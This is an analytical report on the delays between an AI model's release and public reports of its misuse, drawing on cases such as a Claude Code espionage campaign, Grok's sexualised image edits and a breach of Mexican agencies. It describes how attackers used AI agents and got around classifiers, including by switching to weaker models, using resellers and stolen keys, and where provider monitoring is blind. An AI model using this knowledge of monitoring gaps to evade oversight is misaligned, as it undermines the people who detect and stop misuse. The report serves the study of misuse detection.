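# How long dangerous uses of an AI model take to come to light after its release

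## What is being timed: from release to public report

After a company releases an AI model, some people will try to use it to break into computer networks, run frauds or get help with weapons. The public tends to learn of this late, because someone has to make the attempt, someone else has to notice it, investigators have to work out who was behind it and how much the model helped, and somebody has to decide to publish. How long each step takes affects whether watching what people do with a released model can give early warning of something worse.

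### How a model reaches its users, and who can watch

A model's release is the date when people outside its developer can first use it. Many models are hosted, meaning that they run on computers a company controls and customers reach them through an app, a website or a programming interface. That company is the model's provider, and it can see, restrict or end customers' use of the model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer, and run the model on their own machines. No provider sees how it is then used, and nobody can recall it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field written with advisers from 30 countries, that people have retrained many such models to perform harmful tasks or to switch off their safeguards. Evidence of misuse has to come from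 the traces it leaves. For instance, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and investigators learn that from the images and the online trade in models rather than from company logs.

A provider can inspect much more, including the requests, the answers, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering, and the computations inside the model. Automated filters called classifiers do most of the screening, flagging or blocking dangerous requests or answers as they occur. People then follow up. *Threat Intelligence*, from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a team that takes leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cybersecurity parts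 of its usage policy.

Usage monitoring means looking for dangerous use of a released model in provider logs, in the traces that attacks leave, on criminal forums and in incident reports. It can miss dangerous use because each provider sees only its own service. A single exchange with a model also often looks innocent, because the harm depends on what the user does with the answer afterwards.

### Why anyone wants evidence of real use

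Pre-deployment evaluations test what a model can do before its release, so developers can learn that it is dangerous without waiting for misuse. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team responsible for many such tests, described them to Congress in December 2025, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The team gives a model the same hacking tasks it might give a person. Graham said that models could not do most of the basic tasks two years earlier, but by 2025 they were beating humans in some competitions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also tests Claude models before release under voluntary agreements.

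Companies act on results like these without waiting for someone to be caught misusing a model. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) helps explain why observed use matters. It sorts the evidence about malicious use into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do a given harmful thing even once, which testers playing the part of an attacker can usually find out. Performance is how well the system does it, including how reliably, how cheaply, and how much better than the tools an attacker already has. Observed use is whether people use the system for that harm in practice.

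A model may be much less useful for causing harm in practice than it appears. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to name four potential pandemic pathogens. The result drew attention from policymakers and the press. But the exercise did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, so it could not measure uplift, meaning how much more an actor could do with the model than without it. Later studies that made this comparison had more mixed results.

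The gap between performance and observed use is different because it depends on what people do. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but not that anyone uses it that way. Analysts are bad at guessing what adversaries want. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of US government analysts in the 1980s, who feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would let the Soviet Union into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide. Some questions also can't be tested ethically. To learn how a state propaganda agency would use a new model, a researcher would have to give the agency the model.

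Observed use can settle at least some of this, because it can show what exactly people use the model for, who they are and how often they do it. One person asking a chatbot about chemical weapons once is a different risk from dozens of groups asking routinely and following up with questions about the next practical step.

Evidence from observed use has a serious weakness, which Goldstein and Sastry concede. Many malicious uses go undetected, and if they differ systematically from the ones investigators catch, the known cases give a biased picture. Gathering more known cases may not correct the bias. Tests can mislead too, because a tester who fails to get a dangerous result may not have tried hard enough. Neither kind of evidence replaces the other, but only evidence from observed use has to wait until someone does harm or tries to.

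### Five dates and the delays between them

The time between a model's release and a public report of its misuse has up to four parts: from release to the first misuse, from the first misuse to someone noticing it, from noticing to attribution, and from attribution to publication.

The onset delay runs from release to the first dangerous use. The noticing delay runs from that use until someone able to act, whether a provider, a victim or the police, becomes aware of it. The attribution delay runs from noticing until investigators have established who acted, which model they used and what it contributed. The reporting delay also starts at noticing and ends when the case becomes public.

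Since attribution and reporting start from the same moment, they overlap, and adding all four delays together would count some days twice. The time from release to public report is

$$t_{\text{publication}} - t_{\text{release}} = \text{onset delay} + \text{noticing delay} + \text{reporting delay}.$$

The total does not include the time spent on attribution, because attribution can finish before publication, after it, or never. Anthropic commits to identifying who is behind an operation only "where the evidence allows". The information investigators are missing also depends on who noticed the attack. A provider that finds it in its own logs knows from the start which model was used but has to search for the person, while a company that finds an intruder in its network may identify the person and never learn that a model was involved.

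When a case becomes public depends partly on the publisher's schedule. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If a December case and an August case both first appeared in that report, the first would have waited about nine months and the second only a few weeks, even if they were equally hard to investigate.

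### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign whose operators used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision. They targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion campaign. It also made things up, including credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

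| Event | Date | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Code | 24 February 2025 (limited preview); 22 May 2025 (general availability) | Known, but there are two candidates |
| First misuse in this campaign | At most two weeks before detection | Exact day unknown |
| Noticing | Mid-September 2025 | Exact day unknown |
| Attribution | By 13 November 2025 | Date unknown |
| Publication | 13 November 2025 | Known |

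Claude Code has two possible release dates because Anthropic opened it in stages. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* offered it as a "limited research preview", and the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a weblog entry under the same title, dated that announcement to 24 February. Anthropic made the tool generally available alongside its Claude 4 models, a launch Willison covered live on 22 May. February is the right date if release means the first use by outsiders, though the pool of possible attackers grew in May. The model inside Claude Code also changes, and Anthropic did not specify which version of Claude the operators used, so that model may have been released later than the tool.

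In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham stated that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity". This is the only stated start of the campaign, and counting back from mid-September places it at about the beginning of the month, or later. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, dates the campaign only to September 2025.

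The two-week delay is measured from the earliest attack that Anthropic could confirm, so the true noticing delay may be longer. The operators had built their own software to direct Claude, and they must have spent time on that before attacking anyone. Graham also testified that part of the evidence for a Chinese operator was that the people involved kept Chinese national holidays. That is odd for so short a window, because China's 2025 calendar has no public holiday between early June and 1 October. Anthropic may have drawn on older activity by the same operators, or on activity after it had begun banning accounts.

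Claude Code had already been misused before the espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, describes a large-scale extortion operation run with the tool. The company had identified the operation in June, so the onset delay for the tool as a whole was at most about four months from the preview. The espionage campaign came more than six months after the preview.

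An automated alert prompted a human investigation. Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why it had taken as long as two weeks, while Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, thought that was fast for such a complex case. But Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* also argues that the attackers could use the model throughout, working faster than any human team could. That argument holds, although Lee supported it with a rate of thousands of requests per second. Anthropic had corrected that figure the day after publication to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

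Lee's further claim that the targets could not have seen the opening stages, because these took place inside Anthropic's systems, goes too far. Anthropic's full report describes Claude scanning the targets' own infrastructure, and scanning can leave traces in a target's logs. However, no single target could see the pattern across thirty of them.

Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It has not said when it identified who was responsible, but by 13 November it was naming a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, based on the network the operators used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and their working hours, including lunch breaks. Part of the attribution, how much of the work the model had done, was still unsettled after the public report.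 In December, a month after publication, Graham was still calling it a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

If the February date is used, 262 days passed between release and publication. Roughly 190 to 200 of those days came before the first confirmed attack, at most 14 between that attack and its detection, and about 59 between detection and publication. The total is therefore poor evidence that monitoring is slow, because for most of that time this campaign had produced nothing to detect.

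The people who could act also found out at different times. Anthropic knew in mid-September, and the affected organisations and the authorities heard within about ten days. Other companies' security teams, whom Anthropic expected to face the same techniques from many more attackers, could read about it in November. These groups differ in response time, which is how long they need to act effectively after a warning. Replacing vulnerable software across an industry, for example, takes much longer than banning an account.

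A precursor is a lesser or failed misuse that reveals a capability before someone uses it for something worse. Anthropic described the espionage campaign as an escalation from that summer's extortion operation, which makes the extortion a precursor. News of a precursor helps only if it arrives with enough time left to prepare for what follows.

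## How soon after release misuse begins

The onset delay ends with the first dangerous use of a model, and that date depends on what counts as a use. Someone may ask a model for help with a crime and get a refusal or a useless answer, which is an attempt. A success is help that works. Serious harm comes later still, if it comes at all. For any one kind of misuse, the first of each falls in this order:

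$$t_{\text{release}} \le t_{\text{attempt}} \le t_{\text{success}} \le t_{\text{harm}}$$

The most useful end point is the first success, so that

$$\text{onset delay} = t_{\text{success}} - t_{\text{release}}.$$

People probably try to misuse any popular chatbot within hours of its release, so the date of the first attempt is little evidence of what the model can do. The first serious harm comes too late to serve as a warning. The two dates can differ even within one operation because attempts can fail, as most of the attempted break-ins did in the Claude Code espionage campaign.

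Any published onset delay is an upper limit, because investigators may later find an earlier successful misuse. Each kind of misuse of a model has its own onset delay, and some kinds may never succeed.

### Why some misuse starts sooner

Using the best hosted models requires payment and an account that the provider can close, but neither requirement seems to delay criminals for long. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that resells access to Anthropic's models at 5 to 15 percent of the official price, through accounts it has no right to share. A configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users. Demand for such access is growing. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat analysts saw the average advertised price of an AI account on underground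 markets more than double during 2026.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to study how cybercriminals were taking up AI. Those who benefited were mostly people who could already program. Beginners got little from AI coding assistants, partly because they could already get ready-made attack scripts on the forums, which were easier to use. A model that could help with a crime may therefore go unused because criminals' existing methods are good enough. The main exceptions were businesses that already relied on automation, such as social media bots, search ranking manipulation and some romance scams.

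Hughes and colleagues also separate harm that a model makes possible "out of the box" from harm that takes specialist adaptation. If a crime needs extra software around the model, writing it can add months or very little time. Google's analysts described an attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours.

After one group succeeds in misusing a model, others may soon do something similar. Anthropic published its account of the state-sponsored espionage campaign in mid-November 2025. About six weeks later, by late December, a single criminal operator had begun breaking into the first of nine Mexican government agencies, using what Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) calls a similar architecture. The similarity doesn't prove that the operator copied anyone.

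### A fast case: Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available inside the social network X. On 25 December 2025, Musk posted an invitation to try its new image editing. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) explained that any user could now alter any picture on X without the person in it being notified. The Independent puts the feature's start at 29 December, but Musk's post is better evidence of when people could first use it.

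Sexualised editing was common within a week. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and Computer Weekly reported that over half contained people in "minimal attire". These figures don't show when the first abusive image appeared, and some users may have been editing pictures of themselves. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the start of the surge to 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Just before midnight that night, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), users were asking Grok the next day to strip her down to a bikini.

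The earliest official action came on 2 January 2026, when French ministers announced that they had reported Grok's output to prosecutors (Reuters, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny over sexualized images*, 2026). The Paris prosecutor's office said the same day that it would investigate (Durand, Herrero and Marzolf, *France*, 2026). Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026).

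Mass misuse began six days after Musk's post, and official action began after eight. X first restricted the feature on 8 or 9 January, about two weeks after launch. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had by then posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million from a random sample of 20,000 images, but its figure also includes men and children.

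Making the edit took one typed request and no skill, and until the January restrictions it did not require a paid account. Grok also posted the images publicly in reply to requests, so other users could see that the request worked and how to word it, and the technique spread.

The same publicity made the misuse easy to notice. Yukari saw the requests in her notifications, Reuters found more than 20 cases on X, and outside researchers could draw samples large enough for estimates. None of them needed xAI's logs or had to work out which model had made the pictures. Someone who makes the same image at home and shows it to no one leaves none of this evidence, so the Grok case is a poor guide to how quickly private misuse comes to light.

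### Open-weight image and video models

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video generators came up in searches of Reddit and of Civitai, a site for sharing modified models. Two families, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, made up about 86 percent of the hits in Reddit's sexual communities and about 40 percent in its ordinary ones. On Civitai, Wan 2.x accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos, but also 91 percent of the ordinary ones.

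These counts cover sexual content in general, which Kamachee and colleagues use as a stand-in for the non-consensual kind. They were also taken at a single point in time, so they can't be used to tell when any video model was first abused. The history of still images in the same paper is more useful for timing.

In April 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 as a hosted model, with filters on its training data, on users' requests and on the finished pictures. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. In August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model. Users could switch off its filter, and within months there were communities devoted to making non-consensual images with it. Both models could produce photorealistic pictures, but they differed in who controlled access and how well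 their safeguards worked.

Training data also seems to matter. Stability AI removed adult material from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released that November. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images, they got 128 results for the 2.x models and more than 179,000 for the earlier ones. This difference overstates the effect of the filtering, since few people used the 2.x models for any purpose. Based on the paper's ratios, Civitai had roughly 75,000 non-sexual variants of the earlier models and fewer than 1,000 of the 2.x models. But the 2.x models also had fewer sexual variants relative to non-sexual ones, and some users said they abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make sexual images.

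### A slow case: criminals' use of language models

Cybercriminals seem to have been much slower to use language models, at least judging by what they tell each other. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied forum discussions from January to July 2025, when ChatGPT had been public for more than two years. They used an AI tool to search a threat intelligence company's archive and found 12,707 threads. After checking a summary of each for relevance, they kept 163 conversations from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors, and sorted the contents into themes by hand.

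They concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". A small core of innovators was arguing over which models to use and what for, and many of the products sold as criminal chatbots were of little value or outright scams. The most common topic was how to turn mainstream products to criminal ends. Doubts about AI's value made up only 8.8 percent of the material, and worries of every kind, including fear of surveillance by AI companies, made up 17.6 percent. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on threat intelligence, therefore overstates the findings when it sums them up as general scepticism about AI's usefulness.

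The study is also weaker evidence of a long delay before misuse begins than it first appears. Dupont and colleagues left out threads about pornographic and non-consensual images because they considered them peripheral to their question, though these uses caught on fastest elsewhere. They point out that contributors may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some are undercover analysts. Most importantly, forum discussion reflects how widely a practice has spread, not when it first succeeded. In June 2025, in the middle of the study period, when forum members were still debating the use of AI, Anthropic identified the large-scale extortion operation that one capable group ran with Claude Code.

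The speed also varied with the type of crime. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched for AI-related terms in nine communities on Dread, a darknet forum, covering nearly 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from 2018 to January 2026. In the hacking community, talk of AI rose sharply as soon as ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The first mention came 18 months after the release in the bank fraud community and 27 months after it in the money laundering community.

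Those two lags are based on only three mentions for bank fraud and five for laundering, so the exact months are largely a matter of chance. The difference between the communities is probably real, though, because there would have been nearly 70 mentions in the bank fraud community if its members had brought up AI as often as the hackers did.

The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Over that period, discussion of AI grew by 45 percent and mentions of AI agents and related terms by 67 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*. Skilled users were turning to open-weight models, whose use no provider monitors. Sellers offered working tools as well as chatbots, including an autonomous scanner for security weaknesses. Its maker claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines,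 which Bitsight could not verify.

The difference between the two studies' figures isn't a rate of adoption, because Dupont and colleagues read selected conversations from 2025 for their meaning, while Bitsight tracked how often terms appeared on a different set of forums in 2026. The mentions of ransomware that Bitsight counted fell by 49 percent over the same months, and Bitsight thinks police takedowns and moves to closed channels explain part of the drop. If mentions can change for reasons like these, a 45 percent rise in mentions of AI is only weak evidence that its use rose.

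Figures from another company, Flashpoint, warrant even more caution. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* (2026) reports that Flashpoint counted about 362,000 criminal discussions mentioning AI in November 2025 and roughly six million in December, the peak month. It also gives a total of over 1.5 billion, but twelve months at the peak rate would produce only about 72 million. More usefully, Flashpoint's Ian Gray said that criminals were still struggling to combine separate AI tools into one reliable process. That fits a move from curiosity in early 2025 to building in 2026, with dependable use still uneven.

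### When a new tool makes an old model dangerous

Suppose nobody manages to do anything dangerous with a model for a year after its release. Then someone publishes a tool that lets the model carry out long attacks on its own, and two weeks later a criminal uses the two together. The onset delay is 54 weeks if measured from the model's release, or two weeks if measured from the tool's.

Under the definition used so far it starts with the model, so the answer is 54 weeks. But that number on its own makes the attackers look slow when they moved almost at once. It is better to split it:

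$$t_{\text{success}} - t_{\text{model}} = (t_{\text{tool}} - t_{\text{model}}) + (t_{\text{success}} - t_{\text{tool}})$$

The first term is the time until someone produced the missing tool, here 52 weeks. The second is the time attackers took to use it. A similar sequence happened faster with Stable Diffusion. Early abuse of the model mostly targeted celebrities. DreamBooth, a tool that adapts an image model to a particular person from a few pictures, came out a month after the model's release, and private individuals became targets as well.

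The full 54 weeks matters to a developer deciding whether to publish an open-weight model, because the decision is permanent and the danger may appear long after pre-deployment evaluations end. People monitoring usage can use the two-week figure to judge how soon to expect misuse after a powerful new tool comes out.

Sometimes there is no single model whose release date can serve as the starting point. In October and November 2026, attackers used Artex, an open-source tool for testing computer security with AI agents, to steal the access keys that let software use hosted models at the owner's expense. Amazon, whose decoy servers caught the agents, said the stolen keys went into a shared pool that was used to pay for more theft, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The scanner that Bitsight found on sale also runs on keys for OpenAI,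 Anthropic or Google models. In cases like these, it makes more sense to count from the tool's release, provided that at least one of the models was already good enough to run it. If none was, the count starts when a good enough model is released.

The espionage campaign is harder to date this way. Its operators built their own software to direct Claude and never released it, so only they know when they had everything they needed.

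Misuse that is held up by a missing tool may now start sooner, because an attacker can build the tool in an afternoon with a chatbot's help. A newer model can also write software for an older one, so an open-weight model that was harmless when it came out may become more dangerous each time a better model appears.

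## How long misuse goes unnoticed, and who notices it

The noticing delay, counted from the first successful misuse of a model, ends once someone able to act knows of the misuse, even if that person has no idea that a model played a part. The provider, a victim, the investigators a victim hires, outside researchers and the police may all find out at different times, and the earliest of them ends the delay:

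$$\text{noticing delay} = \min(t_{\text{provider}},\, t_{\text{victim}},\, t_{\text{investigator}},\, t_{\text{researcher}},\, t_{\text{police}}) - t_{\text{success}}$$

An observer who never finds out about the misuse has no date to enter in the formula. If no observer finds out, the delay never ends, and the misuse appears in nobody's statistics. An automated alert ends the delay only when a person reads it. If a classifier flags a request within seconds but nobody reads the flag for a week, the delay is at least a week.

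### Who can see what

A provider can notice some misuse before it has hurt anyone. Anthropic says a social media company usually sees an influence operation once the posts are circulating, while the model's provider may see people planning the campaign, choosing targets and writing the material. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform was still being piloted, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

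Providers also learn about offline events when users ask about them. A weapons team in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket whose software it had developed with Claude. The test apparently failed, and within hours the team asked Claude why. But a provider cannot see what happens to material after it leaves its service, so Anthropic relied on public sources and other companies' data to trace the propaganda its users had written.

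A provider is not always the first to notice misuse of its own model. Anthropic says its own detections and investigations found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. Of the other two, it found a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. It found the other, a Kenyan campaign, after OpenAI reported repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform.

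Victims of an AI-assisted attack see its effects, such as strange logins, missing data or a ransom demand, but they rarely see the model's role in it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse had used AI to write malware. A company that finds such malware on its machines usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

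Victims of fraud may not know they are being deceived. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the people looking for a date were personas played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot, so the studio knew about their suspicions before anyone who could have helped them.

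Incident responders, whom organisations call in after a break-in, can trace an attack from the victim's machines back to the attacker's. Unit 42, the threat research and response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated two campaigns in Latin America in 2026. In one, the attackers repeatedly failed to copy protected files and kept correcting their scripts. In the other, they tried nine versions of the same tool within two hours. Unit 42 took this as a sign that a language model was writing the code. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because human programmers in a hurry also produce a series of numbered versions.

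The better evidence was on the attackers' own servers. One group left a chat interface for language models open to the internet, exposing its prompts, plans and scripts, according to Unit 42. The group obtained security certificates for its servers on 27 February, 20 April and 19 June, so its campaign lasted at least 16 weeks. Unit 42 concludes that looking for such mistakes remains the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers. That is probably true, but it won't find attackers who avoid these mistakes.

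Outside researchers can sometimes detect misuse before the provider reports it. The Russian espionage group in the September report broke into hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had described that technique in July, and in August it said that AI had done a significant part of the group's work, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine and steal military drone technology*. Microsoft had seen the attacks and the use of AI independently, while Anthropic could add what the group had done with Claude. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team, warns that the public knows of such misuse only because Anthropic investigated it, but that is too strong for the Russian group.

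Police and governments often depend on one of the others to tell them. In the Grok case, Paris prosecutors acted after ministers had reported the images. For weapons programmes, Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically worked out what happened from recovered hardware and public sources. Investigators can recover hardware only after someone has built it, and usually only after someone has used it. An intelligence service may know much earlier and keep quiet, so misuse may be noticed sooner than the public can tell.

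### The durations in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives many dates and durations, but very few of them show how long misuse went unnoticed. The table lists those that come closest.

| Case | What Anthropic reported | What it measures | What it implies about the noticing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Several days analysing a stolen drone vision system | One task | Nothing |
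| Hacktivist | A month on stolen access keys | Activity | Nothing firm |
| Extortion group's affiliates | About three weeks on one stolen key | Activity on that key | Nothing firm |
| Drone-swarm team | Began in mid-May 2026 | Start | At most about 15 weeks |
| Influenza researcher | Several weeks of use; discovered in May 2026 | Activity | Possibly several weeks |
| Poxvirus grant application | About an hour | One job | Nothing |
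| Reseller relay used for the grant | A matter of days | Activity | Nothing firm |
| Commercial influence operation | Most fake accounts created June–July 2025; signs detected on 11 September 2025 | Possibly noticing | About 6 to 15 weeks, if 11 September is when Anthropic noticed |
| Dating app network | Two weeks in April 2026 | The period Anthropic examined | Nothing |

The length of an operation can be longer or shorter than the noticing delay. When the provider ends the operation by banning its accounts,

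$$\text{length of activity} = \text{noticing delay} + \text{time from noticing to ban}.$$

That spring, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 of them. Anthropic does not specify how long it took to notice. The delay was three days if Anthropic spotted the hacktivist on the third day and watched for the rest of the month, but more than a month if the hacktivist finished after a month and Anthropic found the traces later.

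Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, stole the key from one victim and used it to attack others. The key remained usable for at least three weeks. Here too, its owner or Anthropic may have noticed the extra traffic earlier without connecting it to a crime.

Anthropic's written account of the Russian group has neither a start date nor a detection date, so the delay can't be calculated from it. In the drone-swarm case, a small Russian freelance team began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to write software for drones that could choose and attack targets, including people, without a human decision. Since Anthropic describes its report as covering operations it disrupted by August, it must have noticed this one within about 15 weeks. Counting from the day the accounts opened would exaggerate the delay, because the team created its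 nine accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

The closest thing to a measurement of how long misuse went unnoticed comes from the case of a French advertising agency that, according to Anthropic, ran about 70 fake news websites for paying clients. In June and July 2025, the agency set up most of the accounts that commented on the sites' articles. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. Anthropic may have noticed the coordination that day, or it may have noticed later and given the date of the articles. Later seems more likely, because Anthropic's report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards. If Anthropic did notice on 11 September, at least 11 weeks passed before it disrupted the operation.

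### Weeks of virology and an hour of grant writing

Two of the biological cases in the table show how much the length of misuse can vary. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in either case meant harm, and both kinds of research have defensive uses.

In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher was planning experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu virus adapts to mammals and causes disease beyond the lungs. This work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also produce a virus able to start a pandemic. Anthropic thinks the research group probably had physical access to virus samples.

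The start of the delay is hard to date in a case like this because there may not have been a single first dangerous message. The researcher asked thousands of ordinary questions to get help with the scientific literature, data analysis and study design, and these became worrying only when someone read them together. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical, so a long delay in noticing did less damage than it would have with a better model.

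The poxvirus case went much faster. Someone at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory wanted a grant to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. That person used the more capable Claude Opus 5 to draft the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. Classifiers allowed the work because it was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus.

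The applicant was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers of a relay that resold access to Claude and passed on tens of thousands of messages within days. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to infrastructure shared with a group of accounts it had already banned, which was a more useful clue than the content of the application. A job that takes an hour is over before a human reviewer starts reading the next morning, so only an automatic block, or a check on the customer before the work begins, can stop it.

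Some of the break-ins were nearly as quick. One extortionist went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Other attackers collected login data covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Attacks this fast can be over before anyone notices them, even when people notice quickly.

### The Mexican breach

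The best-documented case that outsiders found is the breach of Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was testing new ways to observe hackers online when it found publicly accessible records of recent attacks. The records included long conversations in which someone had used Claude to break into government networks. Claims Journal (2026) reported on 25 February that the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

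Accounts differ on how long the attacks lasted. Claims Journal reported that they began in December 2025 and continued for about a month. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* says they ran from December to mid-February, about two and a half months. The attacks may therefore have ended weeks before Gambit published its findings on 24 February, or continued almost until then. Anthropic's statement that it "disrupted" the activity fits the longer account better, since there would have been little to disrupt if the attacks had stopped a month earlier.

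Either way, the noticing delay was at most about 12 weeks, from the start of December to Gambit's publication. It was probably shorter, because Gambit must have found the conversations some time before it wrote about them. Gambit also released the research together with an announcement that it had raised $61 million, so the publication date is a poor guide to when it found them.

Gambit seems to have alerted both providers. OpenAI thanked the company for its "outreach", and a representative of Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. It is unclear from this statement whether Anthropic's own systems had already flagged the accounts. Claude initially warned the user about malicious intent, and Claims Journal reports that it continued to refuse some requests after the campaign was under way. At one point it called part of the user's instructions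 "red flags". These exchanges contained evidence of misuse that could have been flagged at the time, even if nobody at Anthropic read them then.

OpenAI said it had identified the attacker's attempts to misuse its models and that the models had refused. Gambit said that ChatGPT had given the attacker advice on moving through the networks and on the likelihood of getting caught. Both statements could be sincere, because a provider has a much better record of the requests its safeguards recognised than of those that looked harmless and went through.

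The victims knew even less, or admitted less. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but these may not have been the same attacks. If they were, someone had noticed within weeks without knowing that the attacker had used Claude. Otherwise, the first people to notice were strangers in another country, because the attacker had left the conversations where others could read them.

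### Where providers are blind

The largest gap in monitoring is open-weight models, which produce no provider logs. Several users in Anthropic's September 2026 report combined them with hosted models. For example, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic could observe the engineering and end it by banning the account, but the finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic can't see whom it monitors or switch it off.

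Providers of hosted models can lack records too, because some business customers have agreements that their requests will not be stored, usually to protect confidential data. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read the earlier ones. In the chikungunya virus case, Anthropic's investigation began with a blocked request that would normally have gone through a service that keeps no records.

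Limited storage can also make a delay look shorter than it was. Suppose a provider deletes unflagged records after 30 days and discovers an operation on the operation's hundredth day. The provider's logs go back only to day 70. Unless other evidence turns up, the earliest misuse it can confirm will be 30 days before discovery, and the published delay will be 70 days too short.

When access to a model is stolen or resold, the provider can still see the requests but not who is really sending them. Stolen access looks like a paying customer's, and the thief's requests may be only a small part of that customer's traffic. A relay sends many people's requests through what looks like one account, so a virologist's questions are mixed with those of a dozen strangers. Investigators may recognise the account as fraudulent but be unable to tell how many separate projects it served.

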